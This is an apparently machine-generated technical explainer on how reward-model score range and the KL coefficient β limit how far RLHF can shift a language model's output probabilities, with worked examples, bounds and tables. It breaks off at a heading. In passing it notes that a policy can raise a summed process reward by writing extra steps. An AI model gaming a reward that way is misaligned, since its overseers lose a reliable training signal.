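# Reward range in RLHF: what unbounded reward-model scores mean for how far training can shift a language model

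## What does the reward range do in KL-penalised training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model already trained on text so that it more often produces outputs that people rate highly. Developers train a second model to score outputs, then change the language model to raise its average score, while a penalty keeps it near the starting model. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) notes that without the penalty, the language model may drift into nonsensical responses.

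The strength of the KL penalty and the reward range together limit how far training can shift the model. The reward range is the highest score minus the lowest over all possible outputs for one prompt. In theory, training can multiply the probability of an output by at most exp(reward range / β), where β is the coefficient on the penalty.

### The policy, the reward model and two training algorithms

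A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities computed for its tokens. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, π(y|x), which gives a probability distribution over outputs y for each prompt x. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) treats the whole output as a single action that earns a single reward, as does much of the theory. The reference policy, π_ref, is the frozen model from which training starts, usually the product of pre-training or of supervised fine-tuning on example answers.

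A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a numerical score r(x,y). Developers train it on comparisons in which a person picks one of two outputs for the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of such choices, the probability that the person picks y over y′ is σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where the logistic function σ turns any real number into a probability. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a checker that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

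OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced by Schulman and colleagues in 2017, to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. In each round, the current policy generates a batch of outputs and the reward model scores them. Another network, the critic, predicts the reward to expect from each point in the text. A token's advantage is roughly how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. It also compares each token's new probability with its probability at the start of the round, and removes the incentive to push the ratio between them outside a narrow band around 1. This clipping restrains each step, but over many rounds the steps can still add up to a large distance from the reference policy. Only the KL penalty works against that.

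Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from Shao and colleagues (2024), does not use a critic, so there is one fewer large network to train. The policy generates a group of outputs for each prompt, and the advantage of an output is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Every token in the output gets this same advantage, and the update uses ratio clipping as in PPO. But GRPO needs several outputs per prompt, and Zhang (2026) points out in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that this takes a lot of computation when a single output is a long episode of work with tools.

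### The objective and its optimum

The theory abstracts from both algorithms and asks which policy is best for the objective itself. For each prompt the objective is

E_π[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

the average score of the policy's outputs minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy. KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over outputs that π generates. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts probability on outputs that are rare under π_ref. The logarithm of a ratio has no unit, so β carries the unit of the scores: it is the price, in points of score, of one unit of divergence.

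The best policy has a closed form. To find it, bring the score inside the logarithm:

E_π[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = −β·E_π[log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)) )].

The inner denominator looks like a policy, but it does not sum to 1 over outputs. Its sum is

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β),

and dividing by Z(x) gives a proper policy, the tilted optimum:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

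The objective equals β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimal policy.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the proof in this form. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the same result from a more general identity and adds the condition for an optimum to exist: Z(x) must be finite. This always holds when there are finitely many outputs or the scores have an upper limit. The formula is much older than language models. Dymetman traces it through statistical physics and control theory, and says the fine-tuning literature largely rediscovered it.

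### Amplification and odds

The amplification of an output is its probability after training divided by its probability under the reference policy. At the tilted optimum this is exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x). Now Z(x) is an average of exp(r(x,y)/β) over the reference policy's outputs, so it cannot be smaller than the value for the lowest score, r_min, or larger than the value for the highest, r_max. It follows that

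exp(−(r_max − r_min)/β) ≤ π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp((r_max − r_min)/β).

The ceiling also applies to whole behaviours, because the probability of a set of outputs cannot grow by a larger factor than that of the output in the set that grows most. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) gives the ceiling for text generation as exp(H/β), where H is the number of steps and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1.

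An output comes close to the ceiling only if it has the top score and nearly all of the reference policy's probability lies on outputs with the bottom score. The comparison between two outputs has no such slack. In the ratio of their probabilities Z(x) cancels, which leaves

π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp((r₁ − r₂)/β).

The last factor is the odds multiplier, and it is exact regardless of the other outputs and their scores. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write it as a shift of (r₁ − r₂)/β in the log-odds. They also note that the optimum still favours the worse output if the reference policy disfavours the better one strongly enough. For a checker that returns 0 or 1, *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) shows that tilting raises the log-odds of success by a constant, here 1/β, however the reference policy divides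 its probability among the correct outputs.

A small example shows how the two quantities differ. One prompt has three possible outputs, A, B and C. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.01, 0.49 and 0.50, and their raw scores are 8, 3 and 1, so the reward range is 7. At β = 1, the products π_ref·exp(r/β) are 29.81, 9.84 and 1.36, and their sum, Z, is 41.01. Dividing each product by Z gives probabilities of about 0.73, 0.24 and 0.03.

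| β | A | B | C | Amplification of A | exp(7/β): range bound, and odds multiplier of A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 15 | 33 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 73 | 1,097 |
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.00004 | 99.8 | 1.2 million |
| 0.05 | 1.000 | 2×10⁻⁴² | 8×10⁻⁶⁰ | 100 | 6×10⁶⁰ |

At β = 1, A becomes about 73 times as likely as before, which is below the bound of e⁷ ≈ 1,097. Training multiplies the odds of A over C by exactly e⁷, from 1:50 to about 22:1.

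Output B loses half its probability even though its score of 3 is above the reference policy's average of 2.05. An output gains probability only if it scores above β·log Z, a kind of average that weights high scores far more than low ones. Here, the rare output A raises that threshold to 3.71.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the same effect for groups of outputs. Suppose every output in one group scores 1, while in another group one output in ten scores 3 and the rest score 0. The first group has the higher average. At β = 2, training also multiplies its probability by the larger factor, but at β = 1 the second group's factor is larger, only because of the outputs that score 3.

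The last row of the table shows how quickly the bound becomes less informative as β falls. No training method can amplify A more than 100 times, because A's probability cannot exceed 1. The range bound is tighter than this trivial limit only when β is above about 1.5. At β = 1 it restricts only behaviours with a reference probability below 1 in 1,097, and at β = 0.05, where the exponent is 140, only those rarer than 1 in 6×10⁶⁰. A particular long output may well be that rare, because its probability is the product of hundreds of token probabilities. But the aim is usually to bound behaviours, and a behaviour that thousands of differently worded outputs would exhibit is less likely to be that rare. At β = 0.05, even a 0/1 checker, whose range is only 1, gives an odds multiplier of e²⁰, or nearly half a billion.

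### Only score differences divided by β have meaning

Adding 100 to all three scores in the example does not change the optimum, because the factor exp(100/β) appears in every numerator and in Z, and so cancels. Scores of 8, 3 and 1 therefore give the same optimum as scores of 0, −5 and −7. The constant can differ between prompts, since each prompt has its own Z. *PoEM* (2026) relies on this when it ignores any part of a reward that depends only on the prompt.

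Multiplying every score by c changes the optimum in the same way as dividing β by c, because exp(c·r/β) equals exp(r/(β/c)). If the scores in the example double to 16, 6 and 2 while β stays at 1, the optimum is the one in the table at β = 0.5.

A value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores. Suppose a pipeline with β = 0.05 first divides the raw scores by 20. The scores become 0.4, 0.15 and 0.05, their range is 0.35, and 0.35/0.05 is again 7. This pipeline has the same optimum as one that uses raw scores at β = 1. Its effective β, the β that would give the same tilted optimum with the raw scores, is therefore 1. When a pipeline divides scores by a fixed number s before applying the penalty, the effective β is s·β. Two runs with the same reward model and the same reported β can thus have optima whose odds differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, and the reported β alone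 does not show which run has a meaningful bound.

### What the bound assumes

The derivation assumes that the reward range is finite. Theoretical papers usually assume this too, rather than prove it. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, for instance, defines the reward model as a function that may return any real number, then assumes that its values lie between 0 and some R_max. A 0/1 checker satisfies this assumption by construction, but a learned reward model may not, because Bradley–Terry training doesn't limit the scores.

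It also assumes that the penalty is exactly β·KL(π‖π_ref), with a fixed reference policy. Only this penalty gives the exponential form. For the reversed penalty, KL(π_ref‖π), *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* finds that amplification at the optimum is β divided by the gap between a normalising constant and the score. In the running example at β = 1, A then has probability 0.83, and the odds multiplier of A over C is about 583, though this figure depends on the reference probabilities. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) adds a chi-squared divergence, which penalises large probability ratios much more heavily, and caps amplification at 1 + R_max/β. For a range of 7, the cap is 8 at β = 1 and 141 at β = 0.05, where the KL penalty alone allows 6×10⁶⁰. Some training for reasoning has no penalty, and so no bound of this kind; *The Invisible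 Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the log-ratio term as optional.

The argument also depends on the next state being the old text plus the chosen token, as it is in plain generation. Liu points out that the argument fails when transitions are random, as they are when a model calls a tool whose reply is unpredictable. An earlier bound for that case, which multiplies the ratios step by step, grows as exp(H(H+1)/β) instead of exp(H/β).

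The bound applies to the exact optimum, which no training run attains. The identity used to derive π* implies, as Zhang states it, that a policy that falls short of the best objective by ε has KL(π‖π*) = ε/β. This KL is an average over outputs, so it can stay small even when a rare output becomes much more likely. Suppose the model in the example could also produce an output D, with a probability of one in a billion at the β = 1 optimum. A policy that moves one per cent of its probability to D makes D ten million times as likely as at the optimum, but loses only about 0.15 points of the objective. That is less than a tenth of what training gains overall (the objective rises from 2.05 to 3.71). A nearly optimal run can therefore break the bound for rare outputs, which are the reason the bound is attractive.

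Training may also shift the model less than the optimum permits, because a policy can't learn from high-scoring responses it never samples. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case for a family of simplified policies, any algorithm must draw at least on the order of N samples from the model, where N is the smaller of the largest amplification at the optimum and exp(R_max/β). A very large permitted amplification can therefore be a sign that training can't reach the optimum in practice.

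### Why the constant matters

Many papers use the tilted optimum to argue that reinforcement learning only reweights what a model can already do. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) concludes from a tilted update that training cannot create a correct line of reasoning absent from the model's original support, meaning the outputs with a probability above zero. This is mathematically correct, but it rules out almost nothing for a language model. Wu and colleagues observe that the softmax function, which turns the network's numbers into probabilities, gives every token a positive probability, so every finite output that the generation rules allow also has a positive probability.

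*SAGE* (2026) makes the more careful claim that the penalty lets training amplify low-probability outputs only in proportion to their initial probability. That is also correct, but how much protection it gives depends on the factor of proportionality. A behaviour that occurs once in a billion outputs stays very rare if the factor is 70, but could become common if the factor is only known to be at most 10⁶⁰.

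Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, show that a rare output overtakes a common one when its score advantage divided by β exceeds the logarithm of how many times rarer it was at the start. In the running example, B starts out 49 times as likely as A but scores 5 points less, so A overtakes it once β drops below 5/log 49, or about 1.28. A's probability changes quickly around this threshold, rising from 15 per cent at β = 2 to 73 per cent at β = 1. Li and Liu suggest that such rapid shifts could explain seemingly sudden changes of behaviour in training.

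A developer who claims that training can raise the probability of a rare behaviour only by a known factor therefore has to give a number for the reward range, measured on the same scale as β. If the behaviour has a reference probability of one in a billion, and the developer wants to show that training cannot raise it above one in a million, the permitted factor is 1,000 and the range divided by β can be at most 6.9. At β = 0.05, the scores of all possible outputs to the prompt, including those nobody has sampled, must lie within about a third of a point of one another.

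## Why does a learned reward model have no fixed range?

The standard way of training a reward model does not fix the range of its scores. The model learns from choices between pairs of outputs, and many sets of scores fit the same choices almost equally well, some with a narrow range and some with a very wide one. The range a model ends up with depends on factors such as how long it was trained.

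### What one point of score means

For each comparison in the data, let r_w be the score of the output that the person preferred and r_l the score of the other. Training lowers the average of the loss

−log σ(r_w − r_l),

the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the choice the person made. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, starts from an older form of the model, in which every output has a positive strength p and beats a rival with probability p/(p + p′). Writing each strength as e^r gives scores that can take any value from minus to plus infinity, so the lack of a range is already there in the definition.

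A score difference of Δ means that people prefer the higher-scoring output with odds of e^Δ to 1. They prefer it 73 per cent of the time when the difference is one point, 88 per cent when it is two points, and 99.9 per cent when it is 6.9 points. In the running example, A scores 7 points more than C, so if the scores are right, people would choose C over A about once in 1,100 comparisons.

With rewards in this unit, the odds multiplier exp((r₁ − r₂)/β) is the preference odds raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the tilted optimum multiplies the odds of one output over another by the odds that people prefer it. At β = 0.05, it multiplies them by the twentieth power of those odds, so even a 52.5 per cent preference, which is a difference of 0.1 points, multiplies the odds by 7.4.

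*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) shows how unbounded scores exaggerate small differences in quality. Suppose people prefer one response to a good reference answer 99 per cent of the time, and another response 99.9 per cent of the time. A reader would see little difference between the two responses, but their scores differ by 2.3 points. Training would multiply the odds of the second over the first by 10 at β = 1, and by about 10²⁰ at β = 0.05. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart, which is one reason they squash high scores with a log-sigmoid before training.

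### The comparisons leave the offset open

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of outputs to the same prompt. Adding any constant C(x) to all the scores for a prompt x therefore leaves the loss unchanged, so no amount of comparison data can determine C(x). The tilted optimum does not depend on C(x) either, so the offset is harmless by itself.

Scores pooled from different prompts are hard to interpret. Suppose one prompt has three outputs with scores from 1 to 8, and a second has three outputs with scores of 108, 103 and 101. Both prompts have a reward range of 7, but a histogram of all six scores runs from 1 to 108. The range across a dataset of many prompts can therefore be much larger than the range for any one prompt. Capping all scores at 10 would leave the first prompt's scores unchanged but make the second prompt's scores identical.

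*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual architecture, in which a language model turns the prompt and output into a vector h, the hidden state, and a linear layer (the head) computes the score as w·h + b. The bias b is one part of the offset. It enters both scores of a pair and cancels in their difference, so the comparisons give it no training signal.

Some developers add a centring penalty. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, penalise the square of the average score in each training batch. This keeps the average over many prompts near zero, though the scores for an individual prompt can still all be well above or below zero. A penalty on the sum of the two scores in each pair would act on every prompt separately. Neither version fixes the scale, because scores of 50 and −50 average to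 zero just as 1 and −1 do. Hong and colleagues still found that, with their penalty, the lengths of the hidden states varied less and the reward models ranked outputs for unseen prompts more accurately.

### Why the scale drifts

Comparisons carry information about the scale of the scores only when some of them conflict. If people prefer one output to another nine times out of ten, the average loss is lowest when the two scores differ by log 9, or about 2.2 points. A smaller gap understates the preference, and a larger one adds more loss on the tenth comparison than it removes from the other nine.

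If all the comparisons between two responses agree, widening the gap between their scores always lowers the loss. The loss is 0.31 at a difference of 1, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10, and it never reaches zero. Preference datasets commonly hold one label per pair, so only conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the gap. A network that ranks all its training pairs correctly can always lower its loss by multiplying every score by a number above 1.

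Xie and colleagues write the gradient of the loss as (σ(Δ) − 1) times the gradient of the score gap Δ. The first factor shrinks as Δ grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap. For a single pair with fixed hidden states, the gap grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of training steps, so training twice as long adds about log 2, or 0.69 points. Someone evaluating the reward model would hardly notice, because the ranking stays the same and the loss was already small. At β = 0.05, however, those 0.69 points multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million. According to the RLHF Book, developers most commonly train reward models for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting. This also stops the scores from growing, but nobody chose the stopping point with their scale in mind.

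Regularisation can make the optimal gap between the winning and losing outputs' scores finite. Label smoothing, which Xie and colleagues include among their baselines, replaces the certain label with a slightly uncertain one. If the smoothed label gives the losing output a probability of 10 per cent, the loss is lowest at a gap of log 9, even when all annotators agree. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* uses a different method.

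A 2026 paper compares coding agents' attempts at the same task by fitting Bradley–Terry scores with a penalty on their squares. It re-centres the scores after every iteration because only their relative values matter later. Weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at each step, also discourages large scores, but less directly.

The strength of the regularisation then determines the scale of the scores. The table gives the best gap between the two scores for one pair on which all comparisons agree, when the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores.

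| Regularisation | Score gap | Odds multiplier at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, 10% | 2.2 | 1×10¹⁹ |
| Label smoothing, 1% | 4.6 | 8×10³⁹ |
| Squared-score penalty, λ = 1 | 0.7 | 7×10⁵ |
| Squared-score penalty, λ = 0.01 | 3.9 | 1×10³⁴ |
| Squared-score penalty, λ = 0.0001 | 7.8 | 1×10⁶⁸ |

Changing the loss also changes the scale of the scores. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin m from the score difference inside the loss, with a larger m for pairs that annotators had rated further apart. If one output is rated 5 and the other 2, m can be 3, and the pair then needs a score gap three points wider to reach the same loss. At β = 0.05, those three points change the odds between the two outputs under the optimal KL-regularized policy by a factor of about 10²⁶. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it brought diminishing improvements.

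Hong and colleagues tested two losses based on the gap between the preferred response's score, r_w, and the rejected response's score, r_l. One was a hinge loss, whose gradient is zero once the gap reaches a set size. The other divides the gap by √(r_w² + r_l²). Doubling every score leaves this second loss unchanged, so the scale of the scores is arbitrary.

The gaps may also grow at different rates for different kinds of text. For the same error, one gradient step on the head's weights widens a gap in proportion to the squared distance between the two hidden states. On the benchmark RewardBench, Xie and colleagues found the smallest distances and the weakest gradients for reasoning pairs, where a correct solution may differ from a wrong one by a single mistake. A refusal and a harmful answer lie much further apart. The score gaps, and therefore the odds multipliers, may differ between these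 two kinds of pairs even if people prefer the better output equally strongly in both. Xie and colleagues measured gradients rather than final gaps, so the size of this effect on the range is uncertain.

Even the best fit to unlimited data may not fix the scale of the scores. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which outputs the developers sampled for comparison. For example, people might prefer the first of three outputs to the second, the second to the third, and the first to the third, each with a probability of 90 per cent. Bradley–Terry scores cannot match all three preferences, because odds of 9 to 1 for each of the first two imply odds of 81 to 1 for the third. The fitted gap between the first and third outputs is close to 4.4 if the second output dominates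 the sample, since nearly all comparisons then involve it, and close to 2.2 if the second output is rare.

### One-sided preferences

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider the extreme case where people always prefer y to y′. The Bradley–Terry model can match this preference probability of 1 only with an infinite score difference, and the tilted optimum then gives y′ zero probability for any β. As the preference probability approaches 1, the KL penalty restrains the policy less and less.

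This matters even when the preference is not unanimous. A 99 per cent preference corresponds to a reward difference of only log 99, or about 4.6 points, but at β = 0.05 that difference multiplies the odds of the better output over the worse one by 99²⁰, about 8×10³⁹. Even if the reference policy produced the worse output a trillion times as often as the better one, the optimal policy would produce the better one about 8×10²⁷ times as often as the worse.

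Small samples can make preferences look more one-sided than they are. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use the example of a true preference of 80 per cent. Three independent comparisons will all favour the better output about half the time, and ten will do so about once in nine. The observed preference is then 100 per cent, and fitting it exactly would again require an infinite gap between the two outputs' rewards.

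In practice, reward models don't reach infinite scores. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since regularised training stops well short of an exact fit, and they consider it crucial for keeping the final policy near the reference policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, lacks this protection. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Fisch and colleagues that found the scores implied by a DPO policy tend towards infinite magnitude. One step in Yang and colleagues' own guarantees assumes that no preference is too close to certain.

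The range is finite only to the extent that the reward model fits its data imperfectly, which makes it an awkward basis for a safety claim. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose replacing the score with the probability that people prefer an output to one drawn from a comparison policy. This probability always lies between 0 and 1. In the running example, with the reference policy as the comparison, A, B and C would score 0.99, 0.69 and 0.31. At β = 1, training would then multiply the odds of A over C by about 2 instead of 1,097.

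### A finite range that nobody can compute

Even when a reward model has no fixed range, its scores stay within finite limits if output length is capped. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual practice of setting a maximum length, which makes the set of possible outputs finite. A trained network computes a finite score for each output, so there is a highest and a lowest score. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ outputs of 1,000 tokens, far too many to score them all.

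Razin and colleagues assume in their proofs that scores lie between −1 and 1, and note that any other bounded interval would do. This assumption is harmless in a theorem, but to guarantee that a real reward model's scores fall in this interval, a developer would have to divide them by a range that nobody knows.

The architecture does give a ceiling. Many language models, including the Llama and Qwen families, end with RMS normalisation, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. If the vector has d coordinates, the result û has a length of at most √d. The network then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, giving h = g⊙û, where ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The score is therefore

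r = w·(g⊙û) + b = (w⊙g)·û + b.

The product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

|r − b| ≤ ‖w⊙g‖·√d.

The bias shifts all scores equally, and the reward range is at most 2·‖w⊙g‖·√d, for outputs of any length.

Hong and colleagues trained reward models from several Llama and Qwen base models on the same 51,200 comparisons and found that the length of w stays close to its initial value of 1. The hidden states h had lengths of about 91 to 93 in Llama-3.2 3B and 174 to 186 in Qwen2.5 3B. If the gains are roughly equal across coordinates, a score can differ from the bias by at most the length of w times the length of h. As a rough estimate, this limit is 92 points in either direction for the Llama model and 180 for the Qwen model, so the full range is at most about 184 points for Llama and 360 for Qwen.

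These ceilings are far too loose to be useful. At β = 1, they allow amplification by a factor of 10⁸⁰ for the Llama model and 10¹⁵⁶ for the Qwen model. At β = 0.05, the Llama ceiling rises to 10¹⁵⁹⁸. Guaranteeing a factor of at most 1,000 would require a β of about 27 for the Llama model and 52 for the Qwen model. But at β = 27, training would multiply the odds of A over C in the running example by only 1.3, so the penalty would also suppress nearly all of the intended effect of training.

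The bound is loose because a score reaches the ceiling only if the normalised state points exactly along w⊙g. Llama-3.2 3B has 3,072 coordinates, and two random directions in that space have a cosine of around 0.02, which corresponds to a score of about 2 points. The 7 points between A and C correspond to a difference in cosine of less than 0.08. The inequality does not establish whether any text could bring the cosine near 1, which would have to be tested empirically.

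### What published scores reveal

Reward models built from different base models therefore don't share a common scale, even when they learn from identical data. The ceiling in the Qwen model is about twice that in the Llama model. In both models, Hong and colleagues found that the distance between the hidden states of preferred and rejected outputs grew throughout the single training pass, and that more and more pairs had distances far above the average. Since the length of w barely changes, this distance is also the largest score gap a pair can have at that point in training.

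Published evaluations tend to normalise reward-model scores, which removes their original scale. Razin and colleagues describe this as common practice before comparing reward models, and do it in their own experiments. *reWordBench* (2025) rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1 before showing how a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, reverses its preference when a few words of the input change. Readers can't tell how many raw points the reversal is worth, so they can't work out its effect at a given β.

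Accuracy, the standard measure of a reward model, does not constrain the range of its scores. It is the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, so multiplying all scores by ten leaves it unchanged, even though this divides the effective β by ten.

### Rewards bounded by construction

Some rewards, such as a 0/1 checker, have a range set by their definition. A language-model judge that rates answers from 1 to 10 has a range of 9, and a rubric that awards points for listed criteria has a range equal to the points available. Whoever writes the rule chooses the unit and the zero point, and training a judge for longer doesn't widen the range.

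| Reward | Range | Largest odds multiplier at β = 1 | Same at β = 0.05 | β for a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 checker | 1 | 2.7 | 5×10⁸ | 0.14 |
| Judge rating, 1 to 5 | 4 | 55 | 6×10³⁴ | 0.58 |
| Judge rating, 1 to 10 | 9 | 8,103 | 1.5×10⁷⁸ | 1.3 |
| Ten step labels of −1, 0 or 1, added up | 20 | 5×10⁸ | 5×10¹⁷³ | 2.9 |

A known range can still be wide. Ratings from 1 to 10, for instance, permit larger shifts than the scores in the running example. But knowing the range lets a developer calculate the β that a given guarantee requires, which would otherwise be impossible.

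The last row concerns process reward models, which label each reasoning step wrong, neutral or correct. If a pipeline averages the labels, the range is 2 for any number of steps. If it sums them, the range grows with the number of steps, and a policy can raise its reward by writing more steps that count as correct.

Outcome reward models learn from examples labelled correct or incorrect, and predict the probability that an answer is right. Used as a reward, this probability has a range of at most 1. The RLHF Book also lists scoring an answer by summing the logarithms of the predictions at each token. This sum has no lower limit, and a single prediction of one in a million lowers it by 13.8. The network computes each probability by applying σ to a raw number, the logit, which can take any value. A pipeline that uses the logit as the reward therefore has no fixed reward range, even though the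 labels were only 0 or 1.

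## If the range is unknown, what can still be said?

A developer who doesn't know a reward model's range can still sample outputs from the reference policy and score them. The distribution of those scores limits how far the tilted optimum can move, whatever the highest and lowest possible scores are. It gives two upper bounds on amplification and an estimate of KL(π‖π_ref). This approach is weakest in the upper tail, because when β is small compared with the spread of scores, the optimum depends on high scores too rare to appear in any sample.

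### Two ceilings on amplification

At the tilted optimum, the amplification of an output y is exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x). Let p be the probability that an output from the reference policy scores at least as well as y. These outputs alone contribute at least p·exp(r(x,y)/β) to Z(x), so

π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ 1/p.

This rank cap holds for every β and depends only on the order of the scores. In the running example, only A scores 8 or more, so p is 0.01 and A's amplification is at most 100, compared with the cap of 1,097 from the range at β = 1. B can at most double its probability, because half of the reference outputs score 3 or more, and C's probability cannot increase.

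For A, 100 is also the trivial limit, since no probability exceeds 1. The rank cap is much tighter for long texts. An answer of several hundred tokens may have a reference probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰, which puts the trivial limit at 10³⁰⁰. If one reference output in a thousand scores at least as well, the rank cap is 1,000. The same cap applies to a whole behaviour if p is computed from the highest score of any output that exhibits it. A one-in-a-billion behaviour therefore stays below one in a million at any β, as long as one reference output in a thousand scores at least as well as the best-scoring example of the behaviour.

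Sampling can estimate p when y has an ordinary score. If 100 out of 10,000 sampled outputs score at least as well as y, then p is about 1 per cent. If none does, p is probably below 3 in 10,000, but it could be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁵⁰, so the sample gives no cap. The rank cap therefore doesn't help with outputs that score above everything the developer has sampled.

The second ceiling uses the reference policy's mean score, r̄. The exponential function is convex, so the average of exp(r/β) is at least exp(r̄/β) (Jensen's inequality). Dividing by this smaller value instead of Z(x) gives

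π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp((r(x,y) − r̄)/β).

This mean-centred bound implies that an output scoring below the reference mean always loses probability. In the running example, the mean is 2.05, so A is 5.95 points above it.

| β | Actual amplification of A | Mean-centred bound | Rank cap | Range bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 100 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 100 | 33 |
| 1 | 73 | 384 | 100 | 1,097 |
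| 0.5 | 99.8 | 147,000 | 100 | 1.2 million |
| 0.05 | 100 | 5×10⁵¹ | 100 | 6×10⁶⁰ |

The mean-centred bound is the tighter of the two for A when β is above about 1.3. It needs only the mean and the output's score. A developer can compute that score for any text, including text the reference policy would never produce in practice. The mean is also easy to estimate. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, a thousand samples give a standard error of about 0.03, and an error of that size changes the bound by a factor of about 1.9 at β = 0.05.

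### How far the whole policy moves

No amplification exceeds exp(range/β), so its average logarithm, KL(π*‖π_ref), is at most range/β. To get a sharper result, write t for 1/β and follow the optimum π_t as t rises from zero. The KL is

KL(π_t‖π_ref) = t·E_{π_t}[r] − log Z_t.

The derivative of log Z_t is the mean score under π_t, and the derivative of that mean is the variance of the scores under π_t. When the whole expression is differentiated, the two mean scores cancel and only t times the variance remains. Adding up these changes gives an exact formula:

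KL(π*‖π_ref) = ∫ t·Var_{π_t}(r) dt, with t running from 0 to 1/β.

If scores lie within a fixed range, their variance is at most range²/4, so the KL is at most range²/(8β²). This bound is tighter than range/β when β is greater than range/8. If the tilt is weak, the variance stays close to its value σ² under the reference policy, and the KL is approximately σ²/(2β²). In the running example, σ² is 1.35, which is a standard deviation of 1.16. The table gives the KL in nats.

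| β | Actual KL | σ²/(2β²) | range²/(8β²) | range/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.027 | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 0.67 | 6.1 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 24.5 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 4.6 | 270 | 2,450 | 140 |

At β = 5 the variance estimate is about a fifth too low, while the range ceilings are 7 and 41 times too high. At β = 1 the estimate is too low by a factor of four, because so much probability has moved to A that the variance has risen to 5.6. At β = 0.05 the estimate is far too high, since the KL cannot exceed log 100 (4.6 nats), its value when A has all the probability. The variance formula is an approximation for weak tilts and is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the KL.

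Suppose the model can also produce a text with a reference probability of 10⁻¹² and a score of 20. The range jumps from 7 to 19, but the variance is the same to nine decimal places. At β = 5, the new text's probability stays below one in ten billion and the KL is unchanged. At β = 1, its probability is still only about one in 85,000, but at β = 0.5 it is 73 per cent. The spread determines the typical shift under a strong penalty, while the range matters only once β is small enough for the extreme output to become likely.

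For a 0/1 checker and a model that succeeds with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). Earlier work uses p(1 − p)/(2β²) to measure how much a model can learn from a question. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) extend this work in *Restoring the Sweet Spot* and show that dividing the centred scores by their standard deviation changes the measure to 1/(2β²) for every question. Their result concerns KL(π_ref‖π), but KL(π‖π_ref) has the same leading term. This term alone can be far too large. At p = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the unstandardised formula gives 50 nats, whereas at the optimum KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.69 and KL(π_ref‖π) is 9.3.

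### Gaussian scores

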